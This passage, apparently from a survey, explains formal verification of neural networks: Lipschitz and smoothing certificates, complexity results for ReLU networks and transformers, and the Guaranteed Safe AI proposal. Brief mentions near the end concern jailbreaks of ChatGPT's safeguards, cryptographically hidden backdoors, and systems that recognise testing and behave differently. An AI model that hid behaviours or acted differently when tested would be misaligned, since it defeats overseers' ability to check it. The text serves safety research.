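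In the example above, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 3, but relaxing both ReLUs together gives a bound of 2, so one reply to Salman and colleagues is to treat several neurons jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev found in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that joint relaxations can do things that single-neuron ones can't, but are still incomplete for general networks unless one splits the input region or adds suitable extra neurons.

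### Limiting how fast the output can change

SortNet, the exception in the table, belongs to a family of networks that have the bound built into their design. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how a known L gives a certificate almost for free. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the label cannot change within

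(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

If L = 1 and the two highest scores are 3 and 1, the radius is (3 − 1)/√2, or about 1.41. The √2 is there because one score can fall while the other rises. The calculation takes a single run of the network and no search.

Standard layers other than attention have a finite Lipschitz constant, but after ordinary training nobody knows the constant of the whole network, and multiplying the constants of the layers usually gives an estimate too large to be useful. Designers therefore force every layer to have a constant of at most 1, which guarantees that the network's constant is also at most 1. Without such a limit, a confident answer is not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which a standard network has a margin of 10.2, but that margin vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. For a network with a Lipschitz constant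 of 1, the answer on the same image is guaranteed not to change within a distance of about 0.24.

This approach has reached the largest networks so far. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many classes. The certificates are deterministic, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose by up to 8 per cent over earlier Lipschitz networks. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, but the competition's verifiers work on networks that somebody else designed and can check many kinds of property. A Lipschitz certificate covers only robustness, and only for a network built to have one.

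### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing makes no demands on the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the standard result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Take any classifier f, and let g(x) be the label that f returns most often when one adds independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in x. Suppose that f returns label A on these noisy copies with probability at least pA, and any other label with probability at most pB, where pA is larger than pB. Then g returns A for every input closer to x than

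R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

measured in Euclidean distance. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99.

Brau and colleagues derive the formula from the same idea as before, that the noise blurs f however erratic it is. If the input moves by a distance d, then Φ⁻¹ of each label's probability changes by at most d/σ. In the worst case, the value for A falls by d/σ and the value for the second most likely label rises by d/σ, so the two values can't be equal until 2d/σ equals their original difference. Solving for d gives R.

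With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

At distance 1, for example, the probability of A could drop from 99 to about 63 per cent, but A would still win the vote.

A program cannot compute pA exactly for a large network, so it estimates the probability from a sample of noisy copies. A lower confidence bound then replaces pA in the formula, and an upper confidence bound replaces pB (*Position*, 2025). If 688 noisy copies all get label A, one can be 99.9 per cent confident that pA is at least 0.99, which gives the radius of 1.16.

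The 99.9 per cent describes the reliability of the sampling, not the probability that an attack fails. At most about one run in a thousand will overstate pA, and the radius from such a run may be too large. Whenever the bounds on pA and pB are right, no change within the radius can alter g's answer, however carefully it is chosen. Larger radii require many more copies. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies, nearly 150 times as many, raises the radius only to about 1.9.

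In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49 per cent on ImageNet at radius 0.5, for a standard network far too large for the exact verifiers of the time. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7 per cent at the larger radius of 1.5, with σ = 0.5. This beats the best method in its own comparison by 2.1 percentage points, but it may not be the best overall. In the ImageNet comparison of *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), the leading methods use diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. These methods are 9 to 12 times slower than the paper's own method.

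The guarantee gets weaker as inputs get larger, at least for changes that touch every pixel. To cover all changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value, as in the CIFAR-10 table, the radius must reach the farthest such image, which is (8/255)·√d away for an image with d values. That distance is 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 12.2 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528. At pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01 the radius is 2.33σ, so σ has to be about 0.75 for the CIFAR-10 image and 5.2 for the ImageNet photograph, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Noise five times as strong as the difference between black and white hides almost everything in a picture. A classifier can remove some of the noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, so a large picture tolerates more noise than a small one, but only to the extent that neighbouring pixels carry the same information.

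### Language models

Language models also have too many possible inputs to test them all. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token inputs. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its outputs must, in the worst case, try every input, because the model could fail on only the last one.

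If each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, up to 5³⁰⁷² images lie within 2/255 of a CIFAR-10 photograph, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Verifiers routinely prove claims about all of those images at once because they look inside the network, and because the images fill a box that two numbers per colour value describe. Language is hard because the sentences that should get the same answer don't fill any box that somebody could write down, not simply because there are so many of them.

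A small change to an image's pixel values usually changes the picture only slightly, but text has no agreed measure of distance that works this way. "Swallow the pills at mealtimes" means much the same as "take the tablets with food" but shares only one word with it. Adding two words, "do not", to the front reverses the instruction.

One way to measure changes to a text is to count edits. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, who bound the Lipschitz constant of each layer with respect to a version of the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. A single run of the classifier then proves that no set of edits up to a certain number changes its label. This guarantee covers typing errors and small manipulations, but not paraphrases. Guaranteeing the same label under more edits isn't always desirable.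 If adding any two words to a medical instruction provably never changes its label, the classifier will give the instruction the same label when "do not" is added.

Such certificates are even harder to obtain for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, because attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Attention multiplies parts of its input by each other, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the input values. A constant does exist for a bounded set of inputs, but it may be far too large to be useful. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention that do have a constant. Agarwal and colleagues object that such limits stop transformers from sharply selecting relevant tokens, which they depend on doing, and that the resulting certificates are too weak to justify the loss. Results so far support this objection, as Brau and colleagues know of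 no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the standard type for images.

Smoothing avoids this obstacle because it doesn't depend on the model's internals, but it needs something to add Gaussian noise to. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a language model that detects attacks on computer networks. It adds the noise to numerical features of the traffic, and the certificates cover changes to those features, not to wording. In every test, the smoothed model withstood more attacks than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. The certificates are conservative partly because each uses only 200 noisy copies of the input.

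All these certificates show that a decision is stable, but as Brau and colleagues stress, a stable decision can still be wrong. If a filter wrongly lets a dangerous request through, a certificate for that decision guarantees that the filter will also let nearby variants of the request through.

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the language model with a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine that computer scientists already have tools to verify. This approach needs no measure of distance between sentences. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states, and each transition between states has a weight. It reads a text token by token, multiplies the weights along each possible path through its states, and adds up the products. The total is a number such as the probability of the text.

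The construction starts from a transformer with one attention layer. For each position, attention computes a weighted average over the earlier tokens. A recurrent network, an older type of network, can compute such an average step by step with running totals. The construction then uses a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text up to some length θ and a column for every possible ending up to the same length. Each entry is the network's output for that beginning followed by that ending. If the table has rank r, meaning that r rows suffice to build all the others, then an automaton with r states reproduces the network's output exactly on texts of up to θ tokens. If the rank is higher than r, one keeps only the table's r most important components, and the error is at most a multiple of what one leaves out.

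With 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, the table has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computing resources required grow exponentially with θ and that they have not tried the method on a real transformer.

They also offer a statistical test for models that can only be sampled. It compares the model's outputs with an automaton and is meant to accept if the total difference between the two probability distributions is below ε and reject if it is above. The proof doesn't fully establish this, because the test's core procedure only distinguishes differences below ε/3 from differences above ε, leaving the cases in between open. A bigger obstacle is the number of samples required, which by their formula is roughly 10⁴⁵ for texts of up to ten tokens.

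Even a model that really is within ε of a safe automaton could be dangerous. With ε = 0.01, one output in 200 could be a text the automaton would never produce.

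## Why general verification is computationally hard

The verifiers in the 2026 competition settled most of the problems they were given, but hardly anybody expects a future verifier to settle every problem quickly. A program that could do so for all ReLU networks could also quickly solve thousands of other problems, in areas such as scheduling and circuit design. Computer scientists have looked for fast methods for those problems since the early 1970s without finding any.

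### NP-completeness

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether a network violates a specification looks like such a problem, since one can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and one can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

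A verifier that returns "holds" must establish that no counterexample exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) points out that complete verifiers such as α,β-CROWN solve this problem, which is coNP-complete. If NP and coNP differ, as most experts believe, then for any proof format that a computer can check quickly, some networks meet their specifications but have no short proof that they do. Faster search wouldn't help with those networks, because the proof itself would be too long.

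### Turning logic into ReLUs

Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause joins three literals with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes all the clauses true at once. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this example:

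(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

To translate it, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Negation becomes 1 − x, and a clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − sum of its literals).

If all three literals are 0, this gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number and the clause gives 1. The three clauses above turn into

- 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),
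- 1 − ReLU(a − b + c − 1),
- 1 − ReLU(b − c − d),

and the network adds them up to get y. For a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 0, the second clause gives 0 and the others give 1, so y = 2. For a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, d = 0, all three give 1, so y = 3 and the formula is true.

The trouble is that a network also accepts fractions. If every input is ½, then every literal is ½ as well, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, and each clause gives 1. The all-½ input would "satisfy" every 3-SAT formula, including those with no solution. So the network needs a further output for each input x,

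ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and at no other value. The specification now forbids exactly one combination of outputs, in which all these extra outputs are 0 and y = 3. Any counterexample is a solution of the formula, and the specification holds only if the formula has no solution. Since the network is hardly bigger than the formula, a fast verifier would be a fast method for 3-SAT.

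Sälzer and Lange show that the original proof by Katz and colleagues failed to exclude fractions, because the corresponding gadget accepted every number between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues repaired it in a later version, and the gadget above is Sälzer and Lange's own repair. Sälzer and Lange also closed a gap in the argument that verification belongs to NP. A counterexample consists of real numbers, which might need endless digits, so it isn't obviously a short witness. They use the on/off states of the ReLUs as the witness instead. Once those states are fixed, finding a matching input is a linear program, and a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution short enough to write down.

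The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs. Verifying a network with 20 ReLUs means solving about a million linear programs, however many inputs and weights it has. For any fixed number of ReLUs, verification takes polynomial time.

### Small networks are hard too

One might hope that the hard cases need elaborate networks, but a single hidden layer is enough. Sälzer and Lange combine the pieces into one output. For the example, let a, b, c and d range from 0 to 1, and let

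y = Σ [ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½)] − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a − b + c − 1) − ReLU(b − c − d),

where the sum runs over the four inputs. Each input contributes at most ½, and contributes exactly ½ only at 0 or 1. Each clause that fails then subtracts 1. So y can reach 2 only if the formula has a solution. This network has 11 ReLUs, and a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m. Finding the maximum of a one-layer network over a box, as in the branch-and-bound example earlier, is therefore already NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

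Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

Having few inputs doesn't guarantee that verification is easy either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer, if the number of layers can grow. The digits of a single number can encode many truth values, and a deep network's output can zigzag many times along one line. For example, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it 30 times gives a zigzag with about a billion straight pieces. Still, most of the competition's networks with few varying inputs were easy to verify.

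Bournez and colleagues extend the result to smooth alternatives to the ReLU, including the sigmoid and GELU functions, for networks with up to six units per layer. In their version of the problem, the verifier only has to distinguish networks whose output comes within a distance δ of the forbidden region from networks whose output always stays more than 2δ away. The problem is still NP-complete, so the hardness doesn't depend on requiring exact answers.

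### Counting and approximating

Someone who can't exclude every violation may want to know how common violations are. Counting solutions is at least as hard as telling whether there are any, because the count answers that question too. The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. In the example, 10 of the 16 ways to set the inputs to 0 or 1 satisfy the formula. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves that counting zeros is #P-complete for networks with three units per layer, if the inputs come from a special set that encodes truth values.

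Sometimes finding a violation is easy and only the counting is hard. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, study models of the form

f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + β_k f_k(x_k),

in which each input has its own function and the results are simply added. Suppose the functions are smooth piecewise curves called splines, and somebody fixes a few of the inputs. Checking whether the model's decision is then the same for all values of the others takes polynomial time. Computing the share of values for which it stays the same is #P-complete. Exact Bayesian inference faces a similar difficulty, because it also has to add up exponentially many cases.

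Sampling avoids part of this problem. For any network we can run, fewer than 20,000 random inputs are enough to estimate the share that cause violations to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. But this estimate is too coarse to reveal much about rare failures. An estimate that is always correct to within some factor, say a thousand, is at least as hard to compute as deciding whether any violation exists, because it must be zero exactly when there are none.

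Fast approximate bounds on the output have a similar limit. It is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that have a solution from formulas in which no assignment satisfies much more than seven eighths of the clauses. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* transfers this kind of gap to the lowest output of a narrow network, again on the special set of inputs. Bournez and colleagues prove that approximating the worst-case output to within any error below ¼ is NP-hard for networks with four units per layer and with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. Unless P = NP, every fast method for computing bounds therefore gives loose bounds on some networks.

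### Transformers

A feed-forward network takes a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer reads texts of different lengths, and without a limit on length there are infinitely many texts to rule out. Theorists usually study a basic question, whether a given transformer answers "yes" to any text at all. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) explains that more useful questions involve answering this one. For example, proving that a transformer answers "yes" only to texts in which a permitted value follows each keyword requires showing that it never answers "yes" to a text that breaks this rule.

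How hard a transformer is to verify depends on its type of attention and the precision of its arithmetic. Softmax attention, which ordinary language models use, gives every position some weight. Hardmax divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. Unique hard attention picks only the leftmost or rightmost of those positions. Many transformers also have position codes, numbers that mark each token's place in the text.

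NEXP is like NP, but the witness may be exponentially long. EXPSPACE, which includes NEXP, contains every problem that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proved the EXPSPACE result in the table. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) deals with texts of limited length.

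| Attention | Precision | Text length | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax | unlimited, or growing with the logarithm of the text length | any | undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Softmax, two layers, no position codes | no fixed limit | any | undecidable | a 2026 theorem reported in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* |
| Unique hard | fixed | any | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
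| Hardmax, arbitrary position codes | fixed | any | decidable, but NEXP-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Softmax or hardmax, repeating position codes | fixed | any | in NEXP | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Hardmax | unlimited | at most n tokens | NP-complete if the problem's size counts n itself, NEXP-complete if it counts only the digits of n | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Two layers that look only backwards | finite | limited | coNP-complete to prove that a given output never occurs | *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* |

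Unlike NP-hardness, the NEXP-hardness and EXPSPACE-completeness results rule out any polynomial-time algorithm for these problems, whether or not P = NP.

Polynomial equations help explain why unlimited precision makes verification undecidable. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that transformers can test whether the counts of different symbols in a text satisfy polynomial conditions of any degree. A transformer can therefore accept only the texts whose symbol counts solve a given equation, so it accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for every equation, so no algorithm can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts any text.

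With fixed precision, verification is hard because a small transformer can check a very long computation. Bergsträßer and colleagues build transformers that accept only complete records of long computations. Each step of the computation fills one row of the text, and a counter numbers the entries in each row. To check an entry, the transformer finds the most recent earlier entry with the same number, which is the one directly above it. A transformer whose size grows polynomially with n can therefore reject every text shorter than 2^(2ⁿ) tokens and still accept a longer one. For n = 10, that length has 309 digits. If attention looks backwards but always picks the leftmost of the best matches, this construction no longer works, and the problem's complexity drops to NEXP.

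No deployed model will ever process a text of that length. Real models compute with a fixed number of bits and have a limited context window, so the last row of the table is closest to practice. Verification is easier there than in the other rows, but it is still hard even for very simple models with two attention layers, one attention head per layer, and no feed-forward layers.

### Networks in a loop

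A controller runs its network repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. Bournez and colleagues study the simplest version of this, in which a ReLU network with four units per layer receives its own previous output as input. They prove that such a loop can carry out any computation a computer program can.

The network stores the program's memory as the base-4 digits of a number, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The memory 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.9375. The whole part, 1, is the first digit, and the remainder, 0.9375, encodes the other two. Because the digits 0 and 2 never occur, there is a gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3, so a continuous function can tell them apart. One of the network's four values is a flag. It becomes positive if the computation reads a forbidden digit,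 and then stays positive.

The difficulty of deciding whether the loop can ever reach a forbidden state depends on how long it runs:

- with a limit of T steps, where the size of the problem grows with T itself, it is NP-complete;
- with a limit of T steps, where only the number of digits in T counts, it is NEXP-complete;
- with no limit, it is undecidable.

This requires exact arithmetic. Bournez and colleagues note that each shift multiplies any error by 4. A standard 64-bit number holds only about 26 base-4 digits, so on a real computer this loop would soon run out of memory.

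### Rice's theorem and Yampolskiy's argument

The broadest claims about AI verification also rest on undecidability. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a particular behavioral property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints a certain password. Given any program P that never prints the password, we can write a new program that runs P and then prints the password. The new program prints the password if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

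This argument applies only to programs that might run for ever. A feed-forward network computes each layer once and stops. If it uses ReLUs, a verifier can decide any linear specification by working through the finitely many on/off combinations. According to Bollig's lecture notes, specifications in linear arithmetic are decidable for feed-forward ReLU networks, but it is undecidable whether a recurrent network, which reads inputs of any length, accepts any input at all. Rice's theorem also concerns only methods that must work for every program, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, even one that could run for ever.

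Language models come closer to the programs Rice's theorem covers when they write down intermediate steps and read them back. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that such models can carry out any computation, given unlimited precision and attention that sharpens as the text gets longer. A real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 has at most about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible full windows. If it always chooses the most likely next token, it must eventually stop or repeat itself, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, though not on any computer anyone could build. An agent that can save files without limit has no such bound, but its operator can impose one by capping storage or the number of steps.

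Yampolskiy goes further than Rice. Drawing partly on undecidability, he treats unverifiability as a general limit on mathematical proofs, software and intelligent agents. The limit holds for any method meant to cover all possible AI programs, but it doesn't rule out verifying individual systems, as the proofs about the aircraft networks show.

He also argues that certainty is never complete, because a verifier needs verifying, and so does whatever verifies it. That is true, and verifiers in the 2026 competition made mistakes. But the problem needn't get worse at each step, because a large, complicated verifier can write out its proof for a small program to check, and people can examine a small program closely. The remaining doubt applies to all mathematics and all computers, so it is no reason to distrust neural networks in particular.

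His point about systems that keep learning is stronger. A proof about one set of weights doesn't carry over to the next, so the developer must either freeze the network or verify it again after each change. Harm is also difficult to specify, and even an infinitely fast computer would need a specification. That difficulty is an even better reason to doubt that anyone will verify a general-purpose AI, but it has nothing to do with Rice's theorem.

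### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The hardness theorems describe how the effort grows for the worst members of an infinite family, so they don't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. 3-SAT is also hard in the worst case, yet engineers routinely solve industrial logic problems with millions of variables. Bournez and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain how verifiers perform on trained networks. They suggest that width and depth may matter less than the number of unstable neurons, which are the ReLUs whose state is still undetermined after the verifier has computed its bounds. By Sälzer and Lange's argument, only these ReLUs add to the number of linear programs.

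This reply is strongest for networks that have already been verified. No theorem guarantees that training avoids the hard cases, and a large network may have millions of ReLUs that the verifier has not yet determined to be active or inactive. People can also create hard cases deliberately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks have hidden behaviours that no efficient inspection can find.

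Developers can choose a design that is easier to verify, and the theorems indicate which restrictions are likely to help. Limiting the number of steps helps, but making the network narrow doesn't. Bournez and colleagues suspect that loops which never magnify differences between inputs are easier to verify, because their construction has to multiply by 4 at every shift. Bergsträßer and colleagues recommend looking for types of transformer that can't encode very large counters.

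Bassan and colleagues give a proven example of this gain in additive models. An additive model sums a separate function of each input, so a verifier can find the worst value of each function separately and add the results. With 20 inputs that have ten possible values each, this takes 200 evaluations instead of 10²⁰. If the inputs are continuous, the difficulty depends on the functions. Checking whether the decision can change takes polynomial time with splines but is coNP-hard with a small neural network for each input, which fits the finding that even networks with one input can be hard to verify. Additive models can express less, however. An additive estimate of risk gives two drugs taken together the sum of their separate effects, so it can't represent a pair that is dangerous only in combination.

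## The proposal to design systems that can be proved safe

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed designing advanced AI systems in general so that they can be proved safe. The 17 authors include Bengio, Tegmark, Omohundro, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and Barrett, who co-wrote *Reluplex*. They want a guarantee about how a system's actions affect the world, and they don't specify how the system must be built or trained.

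### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A system counts as Guaranteed Safe AI if three components together produce a quantitative guarantee about it:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

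The aircraft proofs had no world model to describe how aircraft move, so they couldn't show that the aircraft would miss the intruder. With a world model, the specification can include collisions, which can make it easier to write. Engineers can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define which arrays of pixels show one.

For example, a robot might drive along a corridor with an open stairwell on one side. It can be in the far lane, in the near lane beside the stairs, or on the stairs, which are forbidden. It drives straight when it is in the far lane and steers back there when it is in the near lane.

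Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Here the floor is slippery, and at each step the robot slides one lane towards the stairs with probability p, whatever the action. Nobody knows p exactly, but the engineers are sure that it never exceeds 0.02, so the set contains one distribution for every p from 0 to 0.02. Under the specification, a robot that starts in the far lane must have a probability of at most 0.005 of reaching the stairs within ten steps.

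The verifier has to cover every permitted p, even if p changes from step to step. Suppose somebody gives it two formulas that are supposed to bound the probability of reaching the stairs with k steps left:

- far lane: 0.0004k
- near lane: 0.02 + 0.0004k

With no steps left the true probability is 0 in both lanes, so the formulas are correct there. For larger k, the verifier checks that each bound is at least as large as the average bound one step later, using the worst case p = 0.02:

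far lane: 0.02 × (0.02 + 0.0004(k − 1)) + 0.98 × 0.0004(k − 1) = 0.0004k

near lane: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.0004(k − 1) ≤ 0.02 + 0.0004k

(The 1 is the probability of failure once the robot is on the stairs.) Both checks succeed, so the probability of failure over ten steps is at most 0.004 and the robot meets its specification. The exact worst case is about 0.0035. If the robot also drove straight on in the near lane, the worst case would be 0.016, and the verifier would have to reject it.

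The proof applies only to the world model. If somebody polishes the floor and p rises to 0.05, the proof remains valid for the old floor, but the real probability of reaching the stairs is about 0.021. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such errors with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, behaviour that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and ten steps this is 0.990, so errors in the model could add a risk of nearly 0.01, about twice the robot's allowance. They also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, with a backup controller ready to take over, because simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

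### The levels

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked, regardless of how likely it is to work.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions are implicit in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained black-box simulator | human judges follow their intuitions | improvised tests |
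| 2 | learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for limited properties | randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
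| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | – | hand-written, for comprehensive properties | probabilistic search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | everything people might want, in all contexts | as level 6, but guided by internal states |
| 8 | – | – | as level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
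| 9 | – | – | sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | as level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The robot has a level 3 specification and a level 10 verifier. Its world model is at level 3 if experts have audited it, but Dalrymple and colleagues also place hand-made models at level 4 or 5, so the scale is only approximate. One system can mix levels, for example by having a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

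Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI also allows estimates that converge on the right answer as computing time grows, but at levels 6 and 7 nobody knows how close a given run's estimate is.

For a general-purpose system, the specification may be the hardest part. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm: an action harms somebody if it causes an outcome worse than some default, and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that relieves half of a patient's pain when a better drug was available. The doctor did no harm if the default is no treatment, but she may have if the default is the usual standard of care. Somebody has to choose the default for every situation, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that applying the definition in a complex world model would be difficult. Replacing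 harm with something easier to measure is also risky, because a capable system may satisfy the measure while still doing harm.

### The case against relying on tests and interpretability

Dalrymple and colleagues object to relying on tests for three main reasons. Testers can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody may also have planted a hidden behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect. Finally, a system could recognise that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards.

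Dalrymple and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a failure, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without one. The estimate may also become invalid if other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars.

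Supporters of the proposal compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but engineers reduced failures without formally proving that each bridge was safe.

Their case against interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, is more tentative. They accept that it could strengthen statistical evidence, and that researchers might extract a readable policy from a network and prove things about it directly. But they suspect that a good policy is usually more complicated than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They regard it as an empirical question whether the policy or a model of the world is easier to make readable in a given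 domain.

### Proof-carrying code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already proposed a stricter version in *Provably safe systems*. An AI discovers how to do a task and writes ordinary code for it, together with a formal proof that the code meets a specification that people control. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis. A small checker that the AI did not write confirms the proof, and secure hardware runs only code with a valid proof, so nobody needs to trust the AI.

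This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The checker tests one line at a time, regardless of how the proof was found. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the checker for Metamath, a system that can express all of mainstream mathematics, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

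A blind search for the same proof could take impractically long, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols. But if somebody guesses the right intermediate statements to divide the proof into 20 steps of five symbols each, there are only about 6 billion strings to try. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to be good at such guesses. Programmers usually have an informal argument for why their code works, and its steps suggest where to divide the proof. The robot's certificate was also harder to find than to check, since coming up with its two formulas took some thought and checking them took two lines of arithmetic.

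However, a long proof can still take a long time to check, and some true claims about networks probably have no short proofs. This weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that proof is the only path to safety. They reason from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AI might find. A safe finite system does have a proof, but it may be too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

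Tegmark and Omohundro avoid part of the problem because, in most cases, they wouldn't deploy neural networks. They think networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, conventional code could run it just as efficiently. Either the AI would write that code or interpretability tools would extract it from the network. They call this view controversial, and it has the least evidence of any step in their proposal, because a language model may not contain a compact algorithm that anyone could extract. Dalrymple and colleagues don't depend on it, because they allow an uninterpretable network to propose actions as long as a verifier approves each one.

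### What AI can now prove

Writing proofs by hand is slow. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives seL4, the core of an operating system, as an example. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly one line per person per day.

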